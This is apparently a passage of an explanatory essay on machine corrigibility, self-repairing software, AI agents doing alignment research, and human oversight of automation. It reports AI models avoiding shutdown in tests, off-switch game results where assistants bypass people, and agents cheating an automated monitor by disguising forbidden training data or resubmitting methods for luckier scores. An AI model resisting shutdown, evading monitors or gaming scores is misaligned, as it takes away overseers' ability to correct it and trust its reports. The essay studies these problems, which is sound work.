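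An off switch does not help if the machine decides whether to obey it. Shutting down is worth 0, and a machine with a sign error calculates an expected value of at least +2 for carrying on, whatever it has learned about the person's wishes. This is a common-cause failure because the same mistake causes the harm and defeats the safeguard. If programmers build in a separate rule that makes the machine always obey the switch, the person can follow a strategy worth 0.9 on average. But the problem returns if the machine can find a way around the switch. Carey would rather rely on one small part that engineers have verified than on everything in the machine's model being correct.

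A machine can also become disobedient because its model leaves something out, even if the model contains no sign error. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that learned people's preferences from their orders. When people sometimes gave bad orders, a robot with an accurate model did better than a blindly obedient one, and it obeyed less as it learned more. A robot whose model lacked something people cared about obeyed too little, while one whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more. Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of obedience while the robots' models are imperfect.

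The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example about deleting files. A person knows whether a computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and an assistant knows whether some code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

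| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person. If each could tell the other everything, they would run only compatible code and the average would be 2. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information, short of full communication, sometimes makes the best assistant defer less often.

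The person is also the robot's only source of information in the original game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise argues that whether later systems defer depends on where else they can get information and on whether their confidence matches their accuracy.

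Another objection is that the game assumes a robot whose goal is to serve a person's preferences, which nobody knows how to guarantee. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) therefore proposes a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts shutdown. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework by Nayebi that ranks the system's aims in strict order, so the system doesn't need to be uncertain about preferences. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) goes further by proposing to give a system the goal of being shut down. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a system might manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, but the proposal's defenders consider this less serious. These approaches could avoid Carey's problem only if engineers implement the modified goal or the ranking correctly.

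### How likely is resistance?

The idea that machines will resist correction is so far mostly a prediction from theory. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that to show people could not stop a machine from causing a catastrophe, the theory needs stronger assumptions than its supporters have defended. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Thorstad's dog drops disgusting things it would rather eat when he tells it to. Similarly, a system with even moderate concern for human wishes might shut down when asked, even if it would rather continue.

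Thorstad accepts that this reply fails for a system that is badly confused about human wishes or indifferent to them. Carey's machine with the wrong sign is badly confused in this way. The disagreement therefore depends on how often training produces such systems, which we can't learn from the proofs.

Thorstad discusses a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading AI models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A clear instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later tested three models and eliminated the resistance by explaining how to comply. Unclear instructions seem to account for much of the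 result. But the task was harmless, so the test is weak evidence of how a system would behave if it had a strong reason to continue.

Protecting against resistance can also reduce an agent's performance. Thorstad examines a design by Cullen and colleagues in which an agent has no preference between a shorter and a longer working life. In a small grid game, an ordinary agent presses a button that extends play from two moves to five to collect more coins. The neutral agent presses the button only about half the time, however many coins it would gain. Thorstad wants researchers to establish how common resistance is before designers accept such losses. That is reasonable if people can observe and correct resistance, but less so for failures that allow no second attempt.

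## How far can machines repair themselves and one another?

Several of the objections to letting a failed system repair itself don't apply when a second machine does the repair. Software already restarts failed services without human approval, and AI systems now write security patches and retrain other AI systems. But people have usually decided what counts as a failure and written the test that a repair must pass, and often they must also approve the repair.

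### The self-healing loop

Self-healing software detects and corrects some of its own failures while it runs. It usually follows a four-step loop, which IBM popularised in the early 2000s under the name autonomic computing. The software monitors the system by collecting measurements, analyses them for departures from the state the operators want, plans a response and executes it. It then returns to monitoring, which shows whether the response worked.

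Suppose a website's operators want ten copies of its program running, but monitoring shows only nine responding. The analysis attributes the gap to a crash, the plan is to start a new copy on another machine, and the last step starts it. Kubernetes, a widely used tool for running cloud software, keeps systems in a desired state in roughly this way.

Loops like this are good at recovery, such as replacing a failed server, adding capacity when traffic rises, or restoring the previous version of a program after a bad update. When operators specify the desired state, they define both what counts as a failure and what counts as a successful repair. They also approve the rules in advance, so nobody approves each repair.

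The rules can backfire in conditions their authors didn't foresee, as when AWS's automation kept removing healthy equipment. They can also backfire during a metastable failure, an overload that continues after its trigger has gone. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and normally gets 60, and its customers' software sends a request up to three times if no answer arrives. If a brief surge slows the service so much that answers stop arriving in time, the normal 60 requests a second become 180. The service then stays overloaded after the surge ends. A loop that restarts slow servers would make this worse, because every restart temporarily removes capacity. The operators would have to turn customers away until fewer than 34 new requests a second were getting through.

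### Rules for events nobody predicted

A self-healing loop needs a remedy for each problem, but *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) argues that engineers can also prepare a system for events they can't predict. The paper calls an event unexpected for a system if the system has no representation of that kind of event, or has one but can't match the event to it at the time.

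One proposal is to program machines with reactions to very broad categories of situations. One such rule is "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Separate definitions specify what counts as not understanding, and what slowing down means for each machine. A self-driving car on a highway would reduce its speed, while a factory vehicle would stop at once. In 2011, Japanese motorists who met the tsunami made U-turns and drove away. A self-driving car could do the same with a rule about getting away from danger, even if its designers had never thought about tsunamis.

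Marron and colleagues also want machines to investigate. If a large object blocks a factory vehicle's route, the vehicle could photograph it, look up similar images and nudge it to find out whether it is only an empty box. Designers would have to give the vehicle more sensors and moving parts than its normal work requires. A machine should also detect when it has already tried the same thing without success.

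A machine can sometimes copy others. A car that finds its own lane empty and the next lane full of waiting traffic should probably join the queue, because something is likely to be blocking the empty lane. Since a machine may not detect that it needs help, a passer-by or a control centre should be able to warn it or stop it.

These ideas are sensible, but Marron and colleagues tested none of them. Broad rules can also be wrong. Slowing down on the level crossing at Hixon would have been a bad response, and a car that copies other drivers will copy their mistakes. Designers still need the foresight to describe danger in terms that the sensors can detect. A general description covers far more events than a list would, but it can't help with a danger that looks normal to every sensor.

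The principles are about intervention, apart from a recommendation that machines learn from experience. A car that escaped a tsunami would usually have the same design afterwards.

### AI agents and outages

Marron and colleagues thought machines would need general knowledge of the world. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now provide much of that knowledge, so researchers have begun using them to deal with software outages.

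*Intent-based System Design and Operation* (Anand, Irvene and colleagues, 2025) describes how cloud companies handle frequent problems. Engineers follow written troubleshooting guides, and a tool called Llexus can use AI agents to turn a guide into a plan and carry it out when an incident occurs. This saves time, but somebody must already have written a good guide for that kind of incident. *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems* (Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar, 2025) reviews research in which AI likewise helped to detect and interpret anomalies, while human experts mostly still decided what to do about them. Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar expect AI agents to take over those decisions too, though their review mostly argues for this rather than testing it.

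Early benchmark results were poor. In ITBench, which researchers at IBM and elsewhere published in February 2025, agents resolved 13.8 per cent of staged incidents. In OpenRCA, from about the same time, the best model identified the cause of about 11 per cent of 335 recorded failures. AI models have improved so much since then that these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

The researchers had to know the cause of every failure in both benchmarks to mark the answers. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that an agent can find causes that people have already found or created.

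Anand and colleagues also propose moving from recovery to redesign. Developers often don't know in advance what will trigger a metastable failure, so the proposed system would use data recorded during a failure to recreate the trigger in a safe setting. It would then generate new designs and test each against the trigger until one withstood it. Someone would still have to state the requirement that the outage violated, such as answering 99 per cent of requests within a tenth of a second, and human operators would need to be able to check the system's reasoning. This is a plan for future research, and Anand and colleagues report no trial of it.

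### Why a patch can pass the tests and be wrong

Automated program repair is the older research field that tries to make machines correct code. A typical tool starts with a program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It estimates which lines cause the failure, often by comparing the lines that run in failing tests with those that run in passing ones. It then tries changes and keeps any that make every test pass.

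Tests cover only some of the situations a program will meet. Suppose an online shop crashes when a customer enters an expired discount code, and the new test checks only that the crash has stopped. A patch that deleted the whole discount feature would pass. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches reported for three repair tools and found that the overwhelming majority were wrong and amounted to deleting part of what the program did.

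The more changes a repair tool tries, the more likely it is to accept a wrong patch. If a tool tries 10,000 changes, five of them correct, and 1 per cent of the wrong ones pass the tests, about 100 wrong patches will pass along with the five correct ones. A patch that passes then has about a 5 per cent chance of being correct. If the tool makes better guesses, and 500 of the 10,000 are correct, the chance rises to 84 per cent with the same tests. Language models can therefore make automated repair much more reliable by guessing better, even if the tests don't improve.

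Better tests would help too, unless they are based on the programmers' misunderstandings. A developer asked to approve the patch can catch such an error only by knowing something the tests leave out.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a US Defense Department research agency, ran the two-year AI Cyber Challenge, whose final in August 2025 was a large public test of automatic patching. A similar DARPA contest from 2014 to 2016 used simplified programs on an artificial computer architecture, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the 2025 winners' account of their system. The AI Cyber Challenge used programs from real open-source software.

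Seven teams reached the final. Their systems used language models alongside older techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it fail. The runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), explains that the rules prohibited human interaction. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that teams could not even fix faults in their own systems after deploying them.

*AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 security flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43, submitting patches in 45 minutes on average. DARPA describes this as patching 68 per cent of the flaws "identified", but 43 is 68 per cent of all 63 flaws and 80 per cent of the 54 found. Early coverage gave lower percentages because the organisers had first reported 70 planted flaws. The totals combine seven systems, so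 they don't show what any one system could do.

The organisers defined the planted flaws and the scoring rules, and they checked the submitted patches by hand after the competition, while machines did everything in between.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs, CyberScoop reported. This gap is unlikely to be luck, but its cause is unclear because the systems did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws. For three of the 11 flaws they patched, the systems had no input that demonstrated the flaw, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA arranged to report the unplanted flaws to the software's maintainers.

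Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call this the largest competition so far for fully autonomous systems of this kind. The competition is good evidence that machines can make small, local redesigns. Many of the patches were very small. Four teams produced one-line patches, though one successful patch ran to more than 300 lines. The competition is weaker evidence about failures outside a design envelope in general, because a security flaw is usually found when someone looks for a way to break the program.

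### Agents that retrain other models

AI agents have recently begun to do some alignment research, which is work on making AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten widely studied unwanted behaviours that a model in public use might plausibly show, including agreeing with users' false beliefs, stating known falsehoods under pressure, obeying disguised harmful requests and following instructions hidden in data.

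For each behaviour, Chen and colleagues had five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours to retrain a much smaller model. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's scores and code before they tried again.

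People had written the test of success in advance. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has therefore closed three-quarters of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Unlike an ordinary average, it is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

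The best-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours also improved scores on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing did better than the untrained model in almost all of a set of simulated conversations, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvement did not generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark, and narrow tests cause the same problem in program repair.

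Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human ideas 20 per cent. However, the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest-scoring one would score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

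A monitor, rather than a person, read the code for each method and decided whether the agent could go ahead. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, an agent had disguised forbidden training data to get it past the monitor. The 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that the researchers detected. Because the monitor and the agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, they could also fail for the same reason, which is known as common-cause failure.

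In a second experiment, a model called Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, it had raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent. The version that Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72 per cent. Both scores covered only the same ten behaviours.

Other projects at Anthropic have had similar results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced several named safety failures with minimal human intervention. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. As in Chen and colleagues' study, the agents could measure whether each attempt had improved on the last.

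### The same model without a score to raise

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a harder kind of task. The agents had to answer the central questions of two research papers that had not yet been published, writing a paper on each that was good enough for a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect distribution shift, a difference between the data an AI system was trained on and the conditions it meets in use. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. The researchers behind the original papers then graded the results.

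The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem they met, though Kirgis and colleagues had to repair one bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. They rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, because they thought the experiments were badly chosen and some conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. One agent, for example, tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

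The agents also gave up on promising ideas too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A lack of feedback doesn't fully explain these failures, because the agents had access to AI reviewers whose criticisms largely matched those of the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims and hardly ever reconsidered the research design. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways when the researchers repeated one of the tasks.

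The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which could well do better. Still, the contrast with Chen and colleagues' study is informative because both studies used the same model. The model did well when people supplied a score and it could make many quick attempts, but badly when it had to judge for itself what would count as an answer.

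The experts could see that these papers were bad, but Bowkis and colleagues, in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), worry about errors that experts miss. If agents are under pressure to produce work that reviewers accept, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at catching. Agents may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, or use arguments that people can't evaluate. Because agents share training data and methods, agreement between them would be weak evidence that they are right.

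### Who approves the work at Anthropic?

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research and development its models do. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction in more than 90 per cent of the work.

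The company built this measure from internal records, including Slack messages. It did not classify any of the work as fully autonomous. At that level, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

People check little of this work directly. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged around 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further review and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. People supervise the tasks and can reject the results, so they are involved in changes to the design, but another machine approves most individual actions.

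### Has a machine repaired a failure nobody had described?

The 18 real flaws that systems found in the AI Cyber Challenge come closest to unforeseen failures. Nobody had planted them, and at least some were new to the people who maintained the software. But security researchers had long known the kinds of flaw that the contest covered and had built tools to detect them. The systems found new examples of known kinds of failure, which is useful and no less original than much human repair work.

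Chen and colleagues' agents were further from this, because people had named all ten behaviours and written tests for them. The agents' remedies also mostly followed existing research. For the habit of agreeing with users, 98 per cent of their methods built on one earlier technique. The blog version of the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title limits the claim to well-characterized failures, which fits the experiment better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to improve against if a failure has no benchmark.

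None of these studies shows a machine that recognised a new kind of failure, worked out what a good repair would be and then made it, partly because researchers have hardly tested for this. A benchmark normally needs a known answer, so researchers must describe the failure before they test the machine on it.

To get round this, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the failures of one generation of AI systems using only what people knew about earlier generations. Researchers could then compare its predictions with what went wrong. They also propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test for it. Agents could then start work on a repair soon after the discovery, but somebody would still have to notice the first examples.

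## When do people fail at the job, and what helps?

Somebody still has to notice a new kind of failure, and in a highly automated system that person spends most of the time watching a machine work properly. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the 1940s and have found that people do it badly, however hard they try.

### What automation leaves behind

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers who automate a factory or a cockpit leave people to do the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These include taking over when something goes wrong, which requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a chemical process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An emergency calls for someone better than average, but after years of watching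 a computer do the job, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from a computer within seconds doesn't have time to do that.

Even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way of telling which of its decisions are wrong.

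Automation can also hide a failure by compensating for it. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot kept the wings level by steering harder and harder against the imbalance. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before he regained control. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) cites this case but dates it to 1989. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

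Bainbridge argued mainly from other people's studies, but medicine has since provided more direct evidence of lost skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to point out possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after. This was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may also have changed, but the decline is what Bainbridge would have predicted.

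She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator, and that the system shut itself down if stopping is simple and cheap. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to teach general strategies. She thought it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

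*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues against treating variation in how people work as a liability. Training, procedures and automation are the usual ways to control that variation, but few of them would work if people did not adapt them to the situation.

### Out of the loop

Researchers describe people who no longer control a process directly as "out of the loop". In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested what happens when such people have to take over. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend a choice. The program's role ranged from none, to making suggestions, to deciding everything. Then the program failed and participants had to decide alone.

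People who had used full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked manually. They registered the basic facts just as well but understood less well what the facts meant. The loss was smaller when people had kept some control, which suggests that designers should divide the work between people and automation instead of automating all of it.

Kaber and Endsley tried to find the best way to share work between a person and a computer. They had thirty students eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen, and compared ten levels of automation. The levels divided four jobs between student and computer: monitoring, thinking of options, choosing one and carrying it out. In some trials the automation failed three times, for a minute each time. The students eliminated the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped to carry them out. They eliminated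 fewer when the computer also helped them think of options.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber reported that the advantage of having the computer carry out the task disappeared when the automation failed. People who had worked this way recovered less well, so the arrangement that works best in normal conditions may work poorly in an emergency.

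Later work mostly supports this trade-off. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which more automation improved routine performance but worsened recovery from failures. It also mentions exceptions, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes early results on intermediate levels of automation as mixed.

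In one experiment, 204 students directed simulated air traffic. Half had automation that resolved conflicts between aircraft, while the rest had automation that only highlighted pairs that might conflict. When the automation missed a conflict, the students who had only highlighting resolved it faster. Students caught more of the automation's failures when they trusted it more than usual, but in an earlier study by the same team, greater trust had slowed participants down. Designers therefore can't yet rely on trust ratings to predict when an operator is about to miss something.

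These experiments probably understate the problem. The automation in Griffiths and colleagues' study missed six conflicts in 90 minutes. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours. If a pilot flies 20,000 hours in a career, only about one pilot in 500 would ever experience such a failure.

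Gouraud and colleagues also describe an experiment by Parasuraman and others in which people had to notice when an automatic monitoring system failed. People noticed far fewer failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel than when watching was their only task. Moving attention away from something that almost never fails is usually sensible, so telling people to concentrate is unlikely to stop them from doing so for long.

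### Air France 447

The standard example of people failing to take back control is Air France Flight 447, which *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions alongside Three Mile Island. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had consistent speed readings, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at night while the captain rested.

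The probes cleared within about a minute. By then the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft had climbed, lost speed and begun to stall. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but the pilot at the controls mostly kept it up. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

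The final report of the French investigators, the BEA, closely fits Bainbridge's account. The co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. They had to work out what was wrong from scratch, with several warnings active at once, and the automation that normally prevents a stall was no longer protecting them. Worst of all, the computer treated very low speed readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again, as if lowering the nose had caused it.

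However, being out of the loop can't be the whole explanation. Airbus knew of about 30 earlier cases in which ice had probably blocked probes on the same family of aircraft, and those crews had kept control. The icing was also a known but overlooked problem, since Air France had already begun to replace the probes. Regulators afterwards ordered airlines to replace that type of probe, which makes the emergency rarer, and airlines added manual flying at altitude to their training, which prepares pilots for it.

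### Are people and AI better together?

People who use AI decision aids face a related problem, because they have to decide when to overrule advice that is usually good. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

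The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with, as when they identified birds in photographs, and to lose when the AI was better. Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose an AI is right with probability a, and a person overrules a fraction w of its right answers and corrects a fraction c of its wrong ones. The person improves the result only if

c / w > a / (1 − a)

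If the AI is right half the time, a person improves on its accuracy as long as the share of wrong answers they correct is larger than the share of right answers they overrule. At 90 per cent accuracy, the first share must be more than nine times the second, and at 99 per cent, more than 99 times. Overseers therefore have to become more discerning as the AI improves, while its errors become rarer and probably harder to spot.

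Most of those experiments predate today's AI models, but newer studies have found similar results. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Three language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent, no better than people without them. Those using the models often left out important details or ignored good suggestions, so communication failed as much as judgement did.

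Dividing the work carefully between people and AI can produce much better results. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which involved more than 105,000 women, AI sorted breast scans by risk so that radiologists could concentrate on the suspicious ones. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists using AI found 29 per cent more cancers than those without it, with 44 per cent fewer readings. The trial didn't test AI alone, so it can't show whether radiologists with AI did better than AI would have on its own.

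All these studies measure average performance on familiar tasks, and the formula weights all errors equally. An overseer who slightly lowers average performance could still be worth having if they prevent one catastrophe, as Petrov may have done. Experiments of this size can't measure how often overseers do that.

### Blame and oversight rules

When supervision fails, people tend to blame the supervisor. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. She argues that the nearest person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, though that person may have had little control over what happened. Air France 447 is one of her cases.

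Both the designers and the safety driver were at fault in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) points out that Uber's designers chose not to alert the driver when the vision system had trouble identifying a possible threat. They also gave the car no way to detect a distracted driver. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. The driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

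Ben Green thinks rules that rely on human oversight make this worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so the rules give false reassurance about bad algorithms and let agencies shift responsibility to front-line staff. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable before using it, and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee it.

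Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most prominent rule of this kind. Makers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. This requirement reflects the research, but knowing about a bias does not necessarily remove it.

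High-risk systems were due to come under Article 14 in August 2026. An amending law has since moved the date to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026), so there is no record yet of whether the article works. Green's test would at least produce evidence before an agency used the system.

### Limits that people can reset

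A stop button is of little use if the system acts faster than anyone can press it. In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) argues that slowing an AI system to human speed often removes the reason for using it. He proposes that people set limits on what the system may do and leave it free to act within them.

The strongest limits come with a proof. For example, a self-driving car might be allowed to choose its own manoeuvres as long as it stays far enough behind the next car to stop in time if that car brakes hard. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, and the one behind takes a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. It needs 30 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 105 metres to stop. If the car in front can slow by at most 8 metres per second every second, that car needs at least about 56 metres to stop, so a gap of 49 metres is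 safe.

The proof holds only if those figures are accurate. On a wet road where the rear car can slow by only 4 metres per second every second, the same calculation gives 86 metres. Manheim proposes that software detect such changes in the surroundings and that people, with its help, reset the limits at their own pace. For instance, a program that bans propaganda accounts could stop learning from new data when the accounts' behaviour suddenly changes, and wait for someone to check whether an attacker is manipulating the program.

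Manheim knew of no system that worked like this when he wrote. Stock exchanges use a simpler version, the circuit breaker, which halts trading after a large fall in prices. Its record is mixed. American exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020 and resumed each time. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after investors apparently rushed to sell before the next halt. The proposal also depends on software that detects the change.

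### When there is time to think

Most of the evidence so far is about people who must act or approve while a system is running. Engineers redesigning a system usually have weeks or months, and Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. But an engineer who has to approve hundreds of machine-written changes a day is in the same position as an operator watching a display.

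More time does not guarantee good decisions. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner put people in charge of simulated societies and described the results in *The Logic of Failure* (1989). In one experiment, twelve participants had almost complete power over Tanaland, an imaginary region of Africa, and could intervene six times over ten simulated years. Most caused a disaster. Typically, they improved medical care and food supplies, the population then grew faster than the harvest, and famine followed.

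In another simulation, 48 participants each spent ten simulated years as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen. The successful ones asked why things happened, tested their assumptions and stayed with a problem. The others jumped from one problem to the next or concentrated on a minor one they knew how to solve. Many participants treated each problem separately and did not look for side effects or check what their last decision had done. Engineers make the same mistake when they fix the most recent failure without asking what else the fix will change.

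However, Dörner's participants were amateurs who worked alone and could not try out a decision before making it. Engineers have specialist knowledge, colleagues and test rigs, and they can often reverse a change. The experiments show how people go wrong in an unfamiliar system, but they are weak evidence of how often professional redesign fails.

Kovalenko and Sornette (2012), in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, want decision makers to practise in "crisis flight simulators", on the premise that people learn only by living through crises. That is plausible for habits such as checking results, but a simulator contains only the side effects its makers thought of, so it can't reveal a variable missing from their model.

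### Blind spots and extra parts

*Revising human-systems engineering principles* describes how designers overestimate what an AI system can do and so leave people with tasks that nobody planned for. If the same designers investigate the failure, they may fail to consider their overestimate as a cause.

An outside team is likely to catch some errors that the designers missed, but a company should not treat it as fully independent. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program and ran a million tests on them. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance, evidently because different people find the same parts of a problem difficult.

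A redesign can also cause new accidents. At the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966, a metal plate that the builders had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that people in the cabin could not force open. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out behind such a door and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

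Whether a safeguard is worth adding depends on how often it fails dangerously. If accidents happen at rate λ, and the safeguard prevents a fraction s of them but causes equally bad ones at rate μ, the new rate is

(1 − s) · λ + μ

Suppose an accident happens once in 1,000 years, and a safeguard would prevent 90 per cent of such accidents but cause a new one every 500 years. The total would rise from 1 accident per 1,000 years to 2.1. The rarer the original accident, the more reliable the safeguard has to be, which is a problem for redesign after freak events. Engineers can estimate the share of accidents a safeguard would prevent from the accident they have just studied, but they usually have to guess how often it would cause one.

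### Organisations that expect surprises

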